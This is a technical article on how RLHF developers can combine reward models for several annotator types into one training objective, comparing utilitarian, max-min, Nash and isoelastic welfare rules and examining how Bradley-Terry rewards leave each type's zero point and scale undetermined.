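# Welfare functions for combining the rewards of different annotator types

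## Several reward models and one policy to train

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common method for fitting a language model to people's preferences. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, a function that scores a response to a prompt, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

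The method is simplest when annotators broadly agree. When they don't, developers can sort them into *annotator types*, groups whose choices a single reward function can explain, and fit one reward model per type. Each response then has several scores, but there is only one language model to train. A *welfare function* combines these scores into one number to maximize. The main candidates are the utilitarian rule (maximize the average), the egalitarian rule (maximize the value to the worst-off type), the Nash product (maximize the product of the types' gains), and a looser group of proportional rules, which tie a type's influence to its share of the population.

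### From comparisons to a trained policy

The fitting step rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how reward turns into choice. If type $k$ has reward function $r_k$, the probability that one of its annotators prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ on prompt $x$ is

$$P_k(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The log-odds of choosing one response over another equal the difference in their rewards. Two responses with equal rewards are each chosen half the time, while a response whose reward is higher by 1 is chosen about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 about 95%. The developer fits $r_k$ by maximizing the probability of the recorded choices, which is equivalent to minimizing the sum of $\log(1+\exp(-[r_k(x,y^+) - r_k(x,y^-)]))$ over the type's comparisons, where $y^+$ is the winner and $y^-$ the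 loser. Because the formula depends only on differences in reward, comparisons don't fully determine each $r_k$, which causes problems when several types' rewards are combined into one objective.

The second step trains a *policy* $\pi$, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. With a single reward $r$, the standard objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

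Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, the model before preference training. The KL divergence, $\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. The best policy has a closed form, with $\pi^*(y\mid x)$ proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. One extra point of reward therefore multiplies a response's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that when the penalty is light, a small mistake in combining the preferences can cause a large change in what the model does.

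### Why one policy

A developer with a reward model for each type could also train a separate policy for each type. In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh (2025) give cost as their reason not to. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give two more reasons: a user's type is often unknown once the system is deployed, and a developer may want everyone to get the same answer on questions of truth or safety.

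Cheaper training or better guesses about users could weaken the first two reasons, but they wouldn't help with decisions that affect several people at once. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, work with preferences over kidney allocation and charitable food distribution, among other cases. A kidney goes to one patient, so the decision can't be personalized for each annotator type.

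### Type values and a running example

The *type value* of a policy is the reward that a type can expect from it:

$$V_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r_k(x,y)].$$

Each policy yields a list of numbers, one per annotator type, and a welfare function $W$ ranks policies by ranking these lists. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) set up the problem this way in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, partly to separate the statistical task of learning each type's rewards from the moral choice of how to combine them.

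A small example shows most of the differences between the rules. It has one prompt, three possible responses and two annotator types.

| | Share of annotators | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority type | 70% | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Minority type | 30% | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The policy can be a *lottery* that gives responses A, B and C to the same prompt with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$. The majority's type value is then $3p_A + 2p_B$ and the minority's is $2p_B + 5p_C$. The example omits the KL penalty to keep the arithmetic simple.

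Although B is neither type's favorite, it gives each type 2. A lottery with two thirds A and one third C also gives the majority 2, but it gives the minority only about 1.67. The lottery is therefore *Pareto-dominated*, meaning that another policy is at least as good for every type and better for at least one. The developer can improve any policy that puts some probability on both A and C by moving probability to B, taking two parts from A for every one from C. This leaves the majority equally well off and makes the minority better off. Only mixtures of A and B and mixtures of B and C remain, and the rules differ in which of these they select.

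### Combining before or after averaging

A developer can apply a welfare function before or after averaging over the policy's responses. In the first case, the developer combines the types' rewards for each response and then averages the results. In the second, the developer averages each type's rewards to get the type values and then combines those.

For a weighted sum, it makes no difference whether we average over responses before or after applying the rule. For other rules, the difference can be large. Suppose the rule is the minimum and the policy is the even lottery between A and C. A is worth 0 to the minority and C is worth 0 to the majority, so applying the rule to each response and then averaging gives a score of 0. Averaging first gives the two types values of 1.5 and 2.5, so the score is 1.5. When $W$ is concave, meaning that extra value to a type counts for no more as that type's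 value rises, averaging first never gives the lower score (Jensen's inequality).

Researchers on reinforcement learning with several objectives have long known about the distinction. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which the two orders favor different policies. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) recommends averaging first when people benefit from many runs of a policy. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, chose the other order because they did not want to count a policy as fair if it is unfair in every run and evens out only across runs. Their example compares a coin flip that gives everything to one of two users with a policy that reliably gives each user just under half.

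How much this objection matters depends on what the response is for. If a group will read a single statement, a coin flip between two partisan drafts leaves one side with nothing, so it is natural to score each draft on its own. The system in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) ranked candidates this way, by predicting each participant's score for a candidate and then taking the mean, product or minimum of those scores. A chatbot that answers similar prompts for thousands of people is closer to the many-runs case, where the type values are the better summary.

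Scoring each response separately also makes lotteries unnecessary when there is no KL penalty, because the combined score is itself a reward function and some single response always does at least as well as any mixture. From here on, $W$ applies to type values, so lotteries can matter.

### One family of rules

Three of the four rules belong to one family, called *isoelastic*, with a single parameter $\alpha \le 1$. For positive type values, and type weights $w_k$ that sum to one,

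$$W_\alpha(V) = \Big(\sum_k w_k V_k^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha} \;\; (\alpha \neq 0), \qquad W_0(V) = \prod_k V_k^{w_k}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the weighted average, which is the utilitarian rule. At $\alpha = 0$ it is the Nash product. As $\alpha \to -\infty$, for any nonzero weights, it approaches the smallest type value, which is the egalitarian rule.

Lowering $\alpha$ penalizes inequality more. Suppose a policy gives two equally weighted types values of 1 and 4. Its utilitarian score is 2.5, its Nash score is 2, its score at $\alpha = -1$ is 1.6, and its egalitarian score is 1. A policy that gave both types 2.2 would score 2.2 under every member of the family, which is lower than the unequal policy under the utilitarian rule and higher under the other three.

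The weights are a separate decision. Zhong and colleagues weight all parties equally and acknowledge that this is a normative choice. A developer could use population shares instead. Proportional rules start from how much influence a group should have, and not all of them fit the formula.

### Every rule as a way of setting weights

With several types, the training objective becomes $W(V_1(\pi),\dots,V_K(\pi)) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, with the penalty averaged over prompts as before. The best policy has the same form as in the single-reward case, even when $W$ is nonlinear.

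Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for a smooth, concave $W$. Pick a prompt and move a sliver of probability $\varepsilon$ from response $z$ to response $y$. Type $k$'s value changes by $\varepsilon\,[r_k(y) - r_k(z)]$. Write $\lambda_k = \partial W/\partial V_k$ for the rate at which welfare rises with type $k$'s value, measured at $\pi^*$. Then welfare changes by

$$\varepsilon \sum_k \lambda_k\,[r_k(y) - r_k(z)],$$

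while the penalty changes by

$$\varepsilon\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}\right].$$

Since $\pi^*$ is already the best policy, neither this move nor its reverse can help, and the two changes must be equal. That holds for every pair of responses, so $\sum_k\lambda_k r_k(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$ is the same number for all of them. Solving for $\pi^*$ gives

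$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k \lambda_k r_k(x,y)\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, prove a general version for any concave objective with a KL penalty, one prompt at a time. (Their own interest is in models that get several attempts at a problem.) They also prove the converse, that a policy of this form is the unique optimum. With many prompts the argument still goes through, because a prompt's frequency scales both changes equally and cancels. The $\lambda_k$ are then the same on every prompt. A type that fares badly on medical questions, say, gets a larger $\lambda_k$ on requests for poems too.

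So the best policy is the one that ordinary training would produce on a weighted sum of the types' rewards, and each rule amounts to a way of setting the weights. For the isoelastic family the derivative works out as

$$\lambda_k = w_k\left(\frac{W_\alpha}{V_k}\right)^{1-\alpha}.$$

Under the utilitarian rule, $\lambda_k$ is $w_k$, which is fixed before training. Under the Nash product, it is proportional to $w_k/V_k$, so a type with half the value gets twice the weight. As $\alpha$ falls further, the weight concentrates on the worst-off type. The minimum is not smooth where two types tie for the lowest value, but the policy keeps the same form, with weights that sum to one and are nonzero only for the tied types.

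Except under the utilitarian rule, the developer cannot know the weights in advance, because they depend on the type values at the best policy, which itself depends on the weights. Xiong and Singh therefore break the nonlinear problem into a series of weighted-sum problems. In *FairDICE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) study reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset and instead learn the weights during training. They also prove that a plain weighted sum with the right weights leads to the same policy, but only if the objective includes a penalty for departing from the data.

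The running example shows what goes wrong without a penalty. With the majority as type 1, the weighted scores are $3\lambda_1$ for A, $2\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$ for B and $5\lambda_2$ for C. A wins if $\lambda_1 > 2\lambda_2$, C wins if $\lambda_1 < 1.5\lambda_2$, and B wins in between. If $\lambda_1 = 2\lambda_2$, A and B tie, and every lottery between them has the same weighted score, even though the values for the two types range from 3 and 0 under A to 2 and 2 under B. Choosing among these lotteries still requires the welfare function.

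Maximizing $W$ and maximizing $\log W$ are equivalent only when there is no penalty. Taking the logarithm divides every $\lambda_k$ by $W$, which has the same effect as changing $\beta$. Two developers could therefore both report using the Nash product at the same $\beta$ and end up with different policies.

### Pooled training also aggregates

A developer who ignores the types and fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons still combines the annotators' preferences, but without choosing how. Halpern and colleagues state that with unlimited comparisons and a free score for each response, the fitted Bradley-Terry reward ranks responses by their *Borda score*. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The rankings match because, at the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate must equal its actual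 one, and the predicted rate rises with the response's reward.

In the running example, if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and the alternatives are equally common, the Borda scores are about 0.57 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.40 for C. The pooled reward ranks A, the majority's favorite, first. If the two types are the same size and their rewards mirror each other, pooling can hide the disagreement completely. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, all three responses tie, so the fitted reward provides no basis for choosing the compromise.

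The Borda score also depends on which alternatives the annotators see. Shirali and colleagues show this with two equally common annotator types. One type assigns three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other assigns them 3, 9 and 4. When the third response makes up 2% of the alternatives, the second ranks above the first, but at 4% the first ranks above the second, even though no annotator's preferences have changed. Collecting more comparisons would not remove this dependence, because the result assumes unlimited data.

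## What comparisons do not reveal: zero point and scale

A welfare function combines type values, but an annotator type's choices only partly determine those values. Each type has a *shift*, a constant that a developer can add to its rewards without changing its preferences, and a *scale*, a factor by which the developer can multiply its rewards. Neither causes trouble with a single reward model. A constant added to every response's reward disappears into the normalizing factor $Z(x)$, and doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$, which the developer has to tune anyway. With several types, each has its own shift and scale, but there is still only one $\beta$ to tune.

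### The zero point

Take any function $c_k(x)$ of the prompt and add it to type $k$'s reward for every response to that prompt. The choice probabilities become

$$\sigma\big([r_k(x,y)+c_k(x)]-[r_k(x,y')+c_k(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r_k(x,y)-r_k(x,y')\big),$$

which is what they were before. No number of comparisons can tell the two reward functions apart. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, therefore recommends either imposing a normalization or reading a reward model only through the comparisons and rankings it implies.

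The constant can differ from prompt to prompt because annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, never an answer about medicine with a poem. *ResponseRank* (2025) states the general condition that learned rewards are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons. The comparisons therefore don't determine whether the minority type likes the typical medical answer more than the typical poem, or whether it likes either one more than the majority does. A trained reward model still outputs definite numbers, but their zero point is an arbitrary result of the initialization, the architecture and the training run.

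For the type values, the effect is simple:

$$V_k'(\pi)=V_k(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_x[c_k(x)].$$

The extra term is the same for every policy, so type $k$ still ranks all policies as before. But the term shifts type $k$ relative to the other types, so which type is worst off depends on it. A developer who applies the minimum separately on each prompt faces a different arbitrary constant for each one.

### Strong preferences or careful choices

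Scale is harder to think about, because the Bradley-Terry formula seems to determine it. If annotators of one type pick $y$ over $y'$ 95% of the time, the reward difference is the log-odds, about 3. A difference of 6 would predict 99.8%, which would not fit the data.

The catch is that the formula measures reward in units of *choice noise*, the randomness in a type's answers. Suppose an annotator's impression of a response is $u_k(x,y)+s_k\varepsilon$. Here $u_k$ is how much the response is worth to the type, $\varepsilon$ is a random error with a standard Gumbel distribution, drawn afresh for each response, and $s_k$ is the amount of noise. The annotator picks the response with the higher impression. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution, so

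$$P_k(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{u_k(x,y)-u_k(x,y')}{s_k}\right).$$

The Bradley-Terry model sets $s_k=1$, so the developer recovers $u_k/s_k$, up to a shift. A passionate type for whom the difference is worth 3, with one unit of noise, chooses $y$ 95% of the time, and so does a careful type for whom it is worth 1, with a third of a unit of noise. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), doubling the noise likewise has the same effect as halving the difference in quality between the two options. Either change lowers the rate of correct labels on a pair from 90% to 75%.

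Economists who study consumer choice have argued for decades about whether scale can be separated from taste. Some tried to do so statistically by giving each its own random distribution across people. In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose show that the data identify only the product of the two. They argue that the more elaborate models fit better only because their distributions are more flexible. In *Note on the scale parameter*, Bierlaire cautions that the scale still exists even though the data don't identify it, and that this matters once someone applies the model, which is also a useful caution for welfare functions.

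Noise can be partly separated from reward scale when annotators share one reward function, because any difference in their consistency must then come from noise. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) makes this assumption and estimates how annotators' reliability varies with their characteristics while fitting the shared reward function. It still has to fix part of the reliability function in advance, because otherwise one could multiply reliability by a constant and divide the reward by it without changing the predicted choices. The method could compare noise between annotators of the same type, but not between types, which have different reward functions by definition.

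Annotators seem to differ in how noisy their answers are. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's answers vary within a theme in PluriHarms, a dataset of judgments about harm, relative to a random baseline for that person. Inconsistency varied continuously across annotators, with no clear split between good and bad ones. This doesn't establish that whole types differ in their average noise, but it makes equal noise across types a substantial assumption for a developer to make. The assumption would be reasonable if the noise came mainly from the task, since everyone uses the same interface.

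Allowing the noise to differ is also risky, because an analyst who lets two samples differ in scale can wrongly conclude that they have the same preferences. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016) illustrate this in *Discrete choice models* with simulations in which one sample chose according to a fixed utility function and the other chose at random. They also warn that a group's preferences can look significant or insignificant depending on which group's scale the analyst sets to one.

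Noise can also depend on what a type cares about. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is difficult to notice. Both produce choices near 50–50. Suppose one type cares about tone and another cares equally strongly about subtle factual errors. The errors are harder to notice than tone, so the second type's choices will be closer to 50–50 and its fitted rewards will be smaller.

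If annotators of one type attend equally to every comparison, their fitted rewards are only rescaled. If their attention varies, the fitted rewards can rank responses in the wrong order. In Xing's example, three responses are worth 2, 1 and 0, and in every pair most annotators choose the better response. But they attend five times as closely to the comparison between the second and third responses as to the one between the first and second, so the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the second response above the first.

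### Disagreement inside a type

Annotators within any real type still disagree somewhat, and this also affects the scale of the type's reward. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han et al., 2026) notes that the Bradley-Terry model fits disagreement among annotators by shrinking the reward margin between responses.

The shrinkage can be large. Suppose four fifths of a type's members have a reward difference of 3 in favor of $y$, and the remaining fifth have a difference of 3 against it. The average difference is 1.8, but together they choose $y$ about 77% of the time, which gives a fitted difference of only 1.2. Shrinkage also occurs when all members agree on which response is better. If half have a difference of 1 in favor of $y$ and half have a difference of 5, they choose $y$ 86% of the time, and the fitted difference is 1.8, while the average is 3.

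With many responses, there may be no single set of rewards that reproduces the averaged probabilities. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that training then converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest to those probabilities in KL divergence, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

How a developer sorts annotators into types therefore affects how much each type counts. If a clustering method puts everyone who is hard to classify into one residual type, that type will get small rewards, even though its members may have strong preferences that happen to conflict. A weighted sum will then give the type less influence than its share of annotators would suggest.

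### Unanimity and unbounded rewards

At the other extreme, some types hardly disagree. A response that wins 90% of comparisons against another has a reward advantage of 2.2. The advantage is 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%, and it has no upper limit. If the data contain no dissent, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the advantage is infinite. This can happen by chance, since when 1% of a type's choices go the other way, a sample of 100 comparisons has a 37% chance of including none of them.

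Ford proved in 1957 that the Bradley–Terry model has a unique finite fit to a fixed set of responses only if, however one divides the responses into two groups, each group contains a response that beats some response in the other (cited in Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Preference datasets for language models often have only one or a few judgments per pair, and a flexible reward model may be able to satisfy all of them. In that case, the developer's training choices set the scale of its rewards.

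To see how, take one pair on which every annotator agrees, with reward difference $g$. The loss $\log(1+e^{-g})$ keeps falling as $g$ grows and never reaches its lower limit of zero. If gradient descent acts directly on $g$, starting from zero, then

$$\frac{dg}{dt}=\frac{1}{1+e^{g}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g+e^{g}=t+1.$$

The difference is about 4.6 after 100 units of training time and 6.9 after 1,000. In a real reward model, many responses share parameters, so the difference will not grow this regularly, but it will still depend on when training stops.

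Regularization makes the fitted difference $g$ finite, but its size depends on the strength of the penalty. With a ridge penalty of $\tfrac{\rho}{2}g^2$ per comparison, the best $g$ solves $1/(1+e^g)=\rho g$, which gives about 1.6 when $\rho=0.1$ and 3.4 when $\rho=0.01$. More data has the same effect as a weaker penalty. If a developer applies the same total penalty to two unanimous types, and one has ten times as many comparisons, its penalty per comparison is a tenth as large and its fitted difference is about twice as big. A large type could then gain influence both through its population share and through its inflated rewards.

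### What each rule needs to compare

Social choice theory can describe these gaps precisely. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen extended Kenneth Arrow's framework so that a rule could use numerical utilities as well as individual rankings. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) reviews the work that followed. The theorist decides which transformations of people's utilities leave the meaningful information unchanged, then requires a rule to rank the options the same way after any of them. Here, each annotator type is treated as an individual.

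The most restrictive case allows each type its own shift and scale, so that type $k$'s utility $u_k$ can become $a_k+b_ku_k$ for any $a_k$ and any positive $b_k$. Arrow's impossibility theorem still applies. If the rule must handle every possible set of utilities, respect unanimous preferences, and rank two options using only the utilities of those two, it has to make one type a dictator. Sen proved that knowing the size of each person's gains doesn't avoid this result. A gain has a size only relative to another gain of the same person, and comparing the two requires a third option, which the rule can't use when ranking a pair.

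If each type has its own zero point but all types share a scale, the rule can compare gains across types but not levels. This property is called *unit comparability*. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) prove that if the rule must also treat everyone alike, it can only be the sum of utilities. Roberts explains that weighted sums are also possible without the equal-treatment condition.

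Under *level comparability*, conversely, applying the same increasing function to all utilities preserves the meaningful information, so we can compare who is worse off but not who gains more. From this and a few further conditions, including a mild one on equity, d’Aspremont and Gevers derive leximin, which maximizes the lowest utility and breaks ties by the next lowest. Utilitarianism also satisfies those further conditions, so the characterizations of the two rules differ only in which comparisons they allow.

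d'Aspremont and Gevers thought that once someone accepts comparisons between people at all, the natural assumption is *full comparability*, with one common shift and one common scale. This assumption permits both the average and the minimum, as well as other rules, so measurement alone does not settle the choice between them.

Even under full comparability, a rule can't become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. Roberts gives an example with two people. If utilities of (10, 10) are exactly as good as (8, 14), then they must also be exactly as good as (9, 12) and (6, 18), because the three comparisons differ only by a common shift and rescaling. Most of the isoelastic family therefore needs a meaningful zero as well as a common scale.

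The Nash product also needs a meaningful zero for each type, but it does not need a common scale. D'Aspremont and Gevers do not list this combination. The nearest case they consider has separate scales and a common zero that can move, and they prove that it is no better than having no comparability. The zero has to be fixed, and a *disagreement point* fixes it by specifying the value for each type from which the product measures gains.

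Bradley-Terry rewards on their own fall in the most restrictive case. If the developer assumes that all types are equally noisy, the rewards have unit comparability, which makes a weighted sum meaningful. The minimum is still not meaningful, because it needs a common zero that no amount of comparison data can supply. Shift invariance also underlies a theorem that only affine aggregation, a weighted sum plus a constant, is well defined for these rewards.

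### The rules under shifts and rescalings

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) argue for using voting methods instead of maximizing welfare, because shifting and rescaling the rewards can change which option the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash rules select. This is true of all three rules, but they are not all sensitive to the same changes.

| Rule | Separate constant added to each type | Same constant added to all | Separate factor for each type | Same factor for all |
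|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Same choice | Same choice | Can change | Same choice |
| Minimum | Can change | Same choice | Can change | Same choice |
| Nash product, zero left in place | Can change | Can change | Same choice | Same choice |
| Nash product, gains over a fixed policy | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice |
| Other isoelastic rules | Can change | Can change | Can change | Same choice |

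The table leaves out the KL penalty. With the penalty, even multiplying all types' rewards by a common factor changes the policy under a weighted sum or the minimum, because it is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by that factor. For the Nash product, the effect of rescaling depends on whether the developer maximizes $\log W$ or $W$. Doubling type $k$'s rewards adds $w_k\log 2$ to $\log W$ for every policy, which has no effect on the choice of policy, but it multiplies $W$ by $2^{w_k}$, which is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by $2^{w_k}$.

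In the running example, the majority's rewards for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0, and the minority's are 0, 2 and 5. Changing only the minority's rewards gives the following choices, again with no KL penalty.

| Rule | Original rewards | Minority's rewards doubled | 2 added to minority's rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, 70/30 weights | A | C | A |
| Max-min | B | 60% B, 40% A | 2/3 A, 1/3 B |
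| Nash product, equal weights, zero left in place | 5/6 B, 1/6 C | 5/6 B, 1/6 C | B |

The doubling could happen without any change in what the minority wants. If its annotators took more care and halved their noise, they would choose B over A 98% of the time instead of 88%, and their fitted rewards would double. The utilitarian scores of A, B and C would go from 2.1, 2.0 and 1.5 to 2.1, 2.6 and 3.0, so the top score would move from A, the majority's favorite, to C, the minority's.

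A much smaller change is enough to move A out of first place. If we multiply the minority's rewards by $s$, the scores of A, B and C are 2.1, $1.4+0.6s$ and $1.5s$. B overtakes A at $s\approx1.17$, and C overtakes B at $s\approx1.56$. At the first threshold, the minority chooses B over A about 91% of the time rather than 88%. Differences in attentiveness, clustering or regularization could easily produce a change that large.

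Under max-min, the minority does worse if it cares twice as much. Doubling its rewards makes B worth 4 to the minority and 2 to the majority, so the majority is now the worse-off type. Moving a share $p$ of the probability from B to A gives the majority $2+p$ and the minority $4-4p$. Max-min chooses $p=0.4$, where both get 2.4. On the original scale, the minority's reward has dropped from 2 to 1.2. The policy that maximizes the Nash product does not change, because doubling one factor doubles the product for every policy.

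Adding 2 to the minority's rewards changes no choice probability. It raises every utilitarian score by 0.6, so A still wins. Under max-min, the minority's value in mixtures of A and B becomes $4-2p$, which equals the majority's $2+p$ at $p=2/3$. The minority's value on the original scale falls from 2 to about 0.67.

The policy that maximizes the equal-weight Nash product changes less. If $q$ is the probability of C in a mixture of B and C, the product was originally $(2-2q)(2+3q)$, which is highest at $q=1/6$. After the shift it is $(2-2q)(4+3q)$, which is highest at $q=0$. Mixing A into B with probability $p$ doesn't help either, since the product is then $(2+p)(4-2p)=8-2p^2$. The policy now always chooses B, and the minority's value on the original scale drops from 2.5 to 2.

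## The utilitarian rule: maximize the average reward

The utilitarian rule scores a policy by the weighted average of its type values, $\sum_k w_k V_k(\pi)$. If each type's weight is its share of the annotators, this is the average reward per person. The weights are fixed before training, so a developer can average the types' reward models once and train on the result as a single reward model.

Supporters of the rule think a choice should depend on how much people gain or lose, not only on how many people are on each side. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) gives the example of someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, who will naturally ask which friend would enjoy it most.

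### Harsanyi's theorem

A rule could take the strength of preferences into account without adding them up. In 1955 Harsanyi proved that, under three premises, adding them up is the only option. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the premises as conditions on how we rank lotteries:

1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. Each outcome then has a number, the person's utility, and a lottery is better for that person when its expected utility is higher.
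2. The overall ranking of lotteries obeys the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the *ex ante Pareto* principle.

It follows that the overall ranking is by a weighted sum of people's utilities, with positive weights.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with two people who receive fruit. The same steps work for two annotator types. Let $S(v_1,v_2)$ be the overall utility of an outcome worth $v_1$ to the first type and $v_2$ to the second, with $S(0,0)=0$. Now compare two coin flips. The first gives $(v_1,v_2)$ on heads and $(0,0)$ on tails. The second gives $(v_1,0)$ on heads and $(0,v_2)$ on tails. Each type expects the same from both, so by the third premise they are equally good overall.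 By the second premise, a coin flip is worth the average of its two outcomes, so

$$S(v_1,v_2)=S(v_1,0)+S(0,v_2).$$

Similarly, a coin flip between $(v_1,0)$ and $(0,0)$ is as good for both types as getting $(v_1/2,0)$ for sure, so halving $v_1$ halves $S(v_1,0)$. The same reasoning works for any other probability, so each term is proportional to one type's value, and $S(v_1,v_2)=w_1v_1+w_2v_2$.

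Any other rule violates one of the premises. In the running example, always giving A and always giving C both score 0 under max-min, but the even lottery between them scores 1.5. Expected utility theory doesn't allow a mixture of two equally good options to be better than both. A developer could avoid this by applying the minimum to each response before averaging, but that violates the Pareto premise. A response worth 1 to each type would then score 1 and the lottery would score 0, even though both types expect more from the lottery (1.5 and 2.5).

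Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject ex ante Pareto, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite objections to the expected utility axioms. The expected utility premise seems weakest for a chatbot that answers similar prompts thousands of times. Over that many answers, an even lottery between A and C involves little risk, because each type reliably gets its favorite about half the time. Preferring this lottery to always giving A is a judgment about sharing, which a premise about rational risk-taking doesn't obviously rule out.

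The first premise also requires more than reward models provide. Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between lotteries, but annotators compare single responses, and the fitted rewards are in units of choice noise. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 imply that the majority type is indifferent between B and a lottery with two thirds A and one third C, but no annotator was asked about such a lottery. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark similarly objected that utilities inferred from lotteries might not measure well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" never had a precise scale of its own, so this dispute is largely about words. For reward models, a developer could test at least part of the question by asking annotators to choose between lotteries and checking whether the fitted rewards predict their answers.

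### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. As Greaves explains, multiplying a person's utility function by any positive number leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, so the theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. For example, if the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, doubling the minority's rewards gives the same objective as raising the minority's weight to 0.6. A claim that two types have equal weight per person therefore means little until someone fixes the units of their rewards.

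*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a separate argument Harsanyi made for equal weights. An impartial decision-maker should imagine having an equal chance of being any member of the group, and then maximize expected utility. This weights each annotator type by its share of the population. The argument still requires a way to compare one person's gain with another's. Harsanyi accepted that such comparisons are easy to get wrong, but denied that this makes them meaningless.

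Alignment researchers mostly use the theorem to justify the form of the objective. Wojtowicz and colleagues, for example, cite it as their reason for considering only weighted sums, and then take the weights as given.

### An argument from what the data can show

Shirali and colleagues reach the weighted sum by a different route. Suppose a rule $f$ takes the types' rewards for a response and returns one combined reward. The comparisons don't determine each type's shift, so many sets of rewards fit them equally well. Shirali and colleagues require $f$ to order the responses the same way for all of these sets. They conclude that, under weak regularity conditions, $f$ must be affine:

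$$f(r_1,\dots,r_K)=a+\sum_k w_k r_k.$$

They take this to rule out max-min and the Nash product. Among affine rules, they favor averaging across people because any other choice would count people unequally, which they think requires a strong justification.

To see why the result holds, take two types and suppose that $f$ ranks rewards of (3, 0) and (2, 2) as equally good. If we add $c_1$ to the first type's rewards and $c_2$ to the second's, the two must still tie. A gain of 1 for the first type therefore makes up for a loss of 2 for the second, wherever they start. A gain of 1/2 must also make up for a loss of 1, since making that change twice gives the original one. The exchange rate between the types is then the same everywhere, so $f$ ranks responses by a weighted sum, here with weights in the ratio 2 to 1.

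Strictly, this shows only that $f$ must order responses as some weighted sum does. For example, the exponential of a weighted sum isn't affine, but it still gives the same order after every shift. The published proof assumes that shifts preserve differences in the combined reward, while the formal condition requires only that they preserve the order. The conclusion does hold if shifts must leave the trained policy unchanged, which is how Shirali and colleagues describe a well-defined problem elsewhere in the paper. With a KL penalty, the relative probability of two responses depends on the difference between their combined rewards, so those differences must stay the same.

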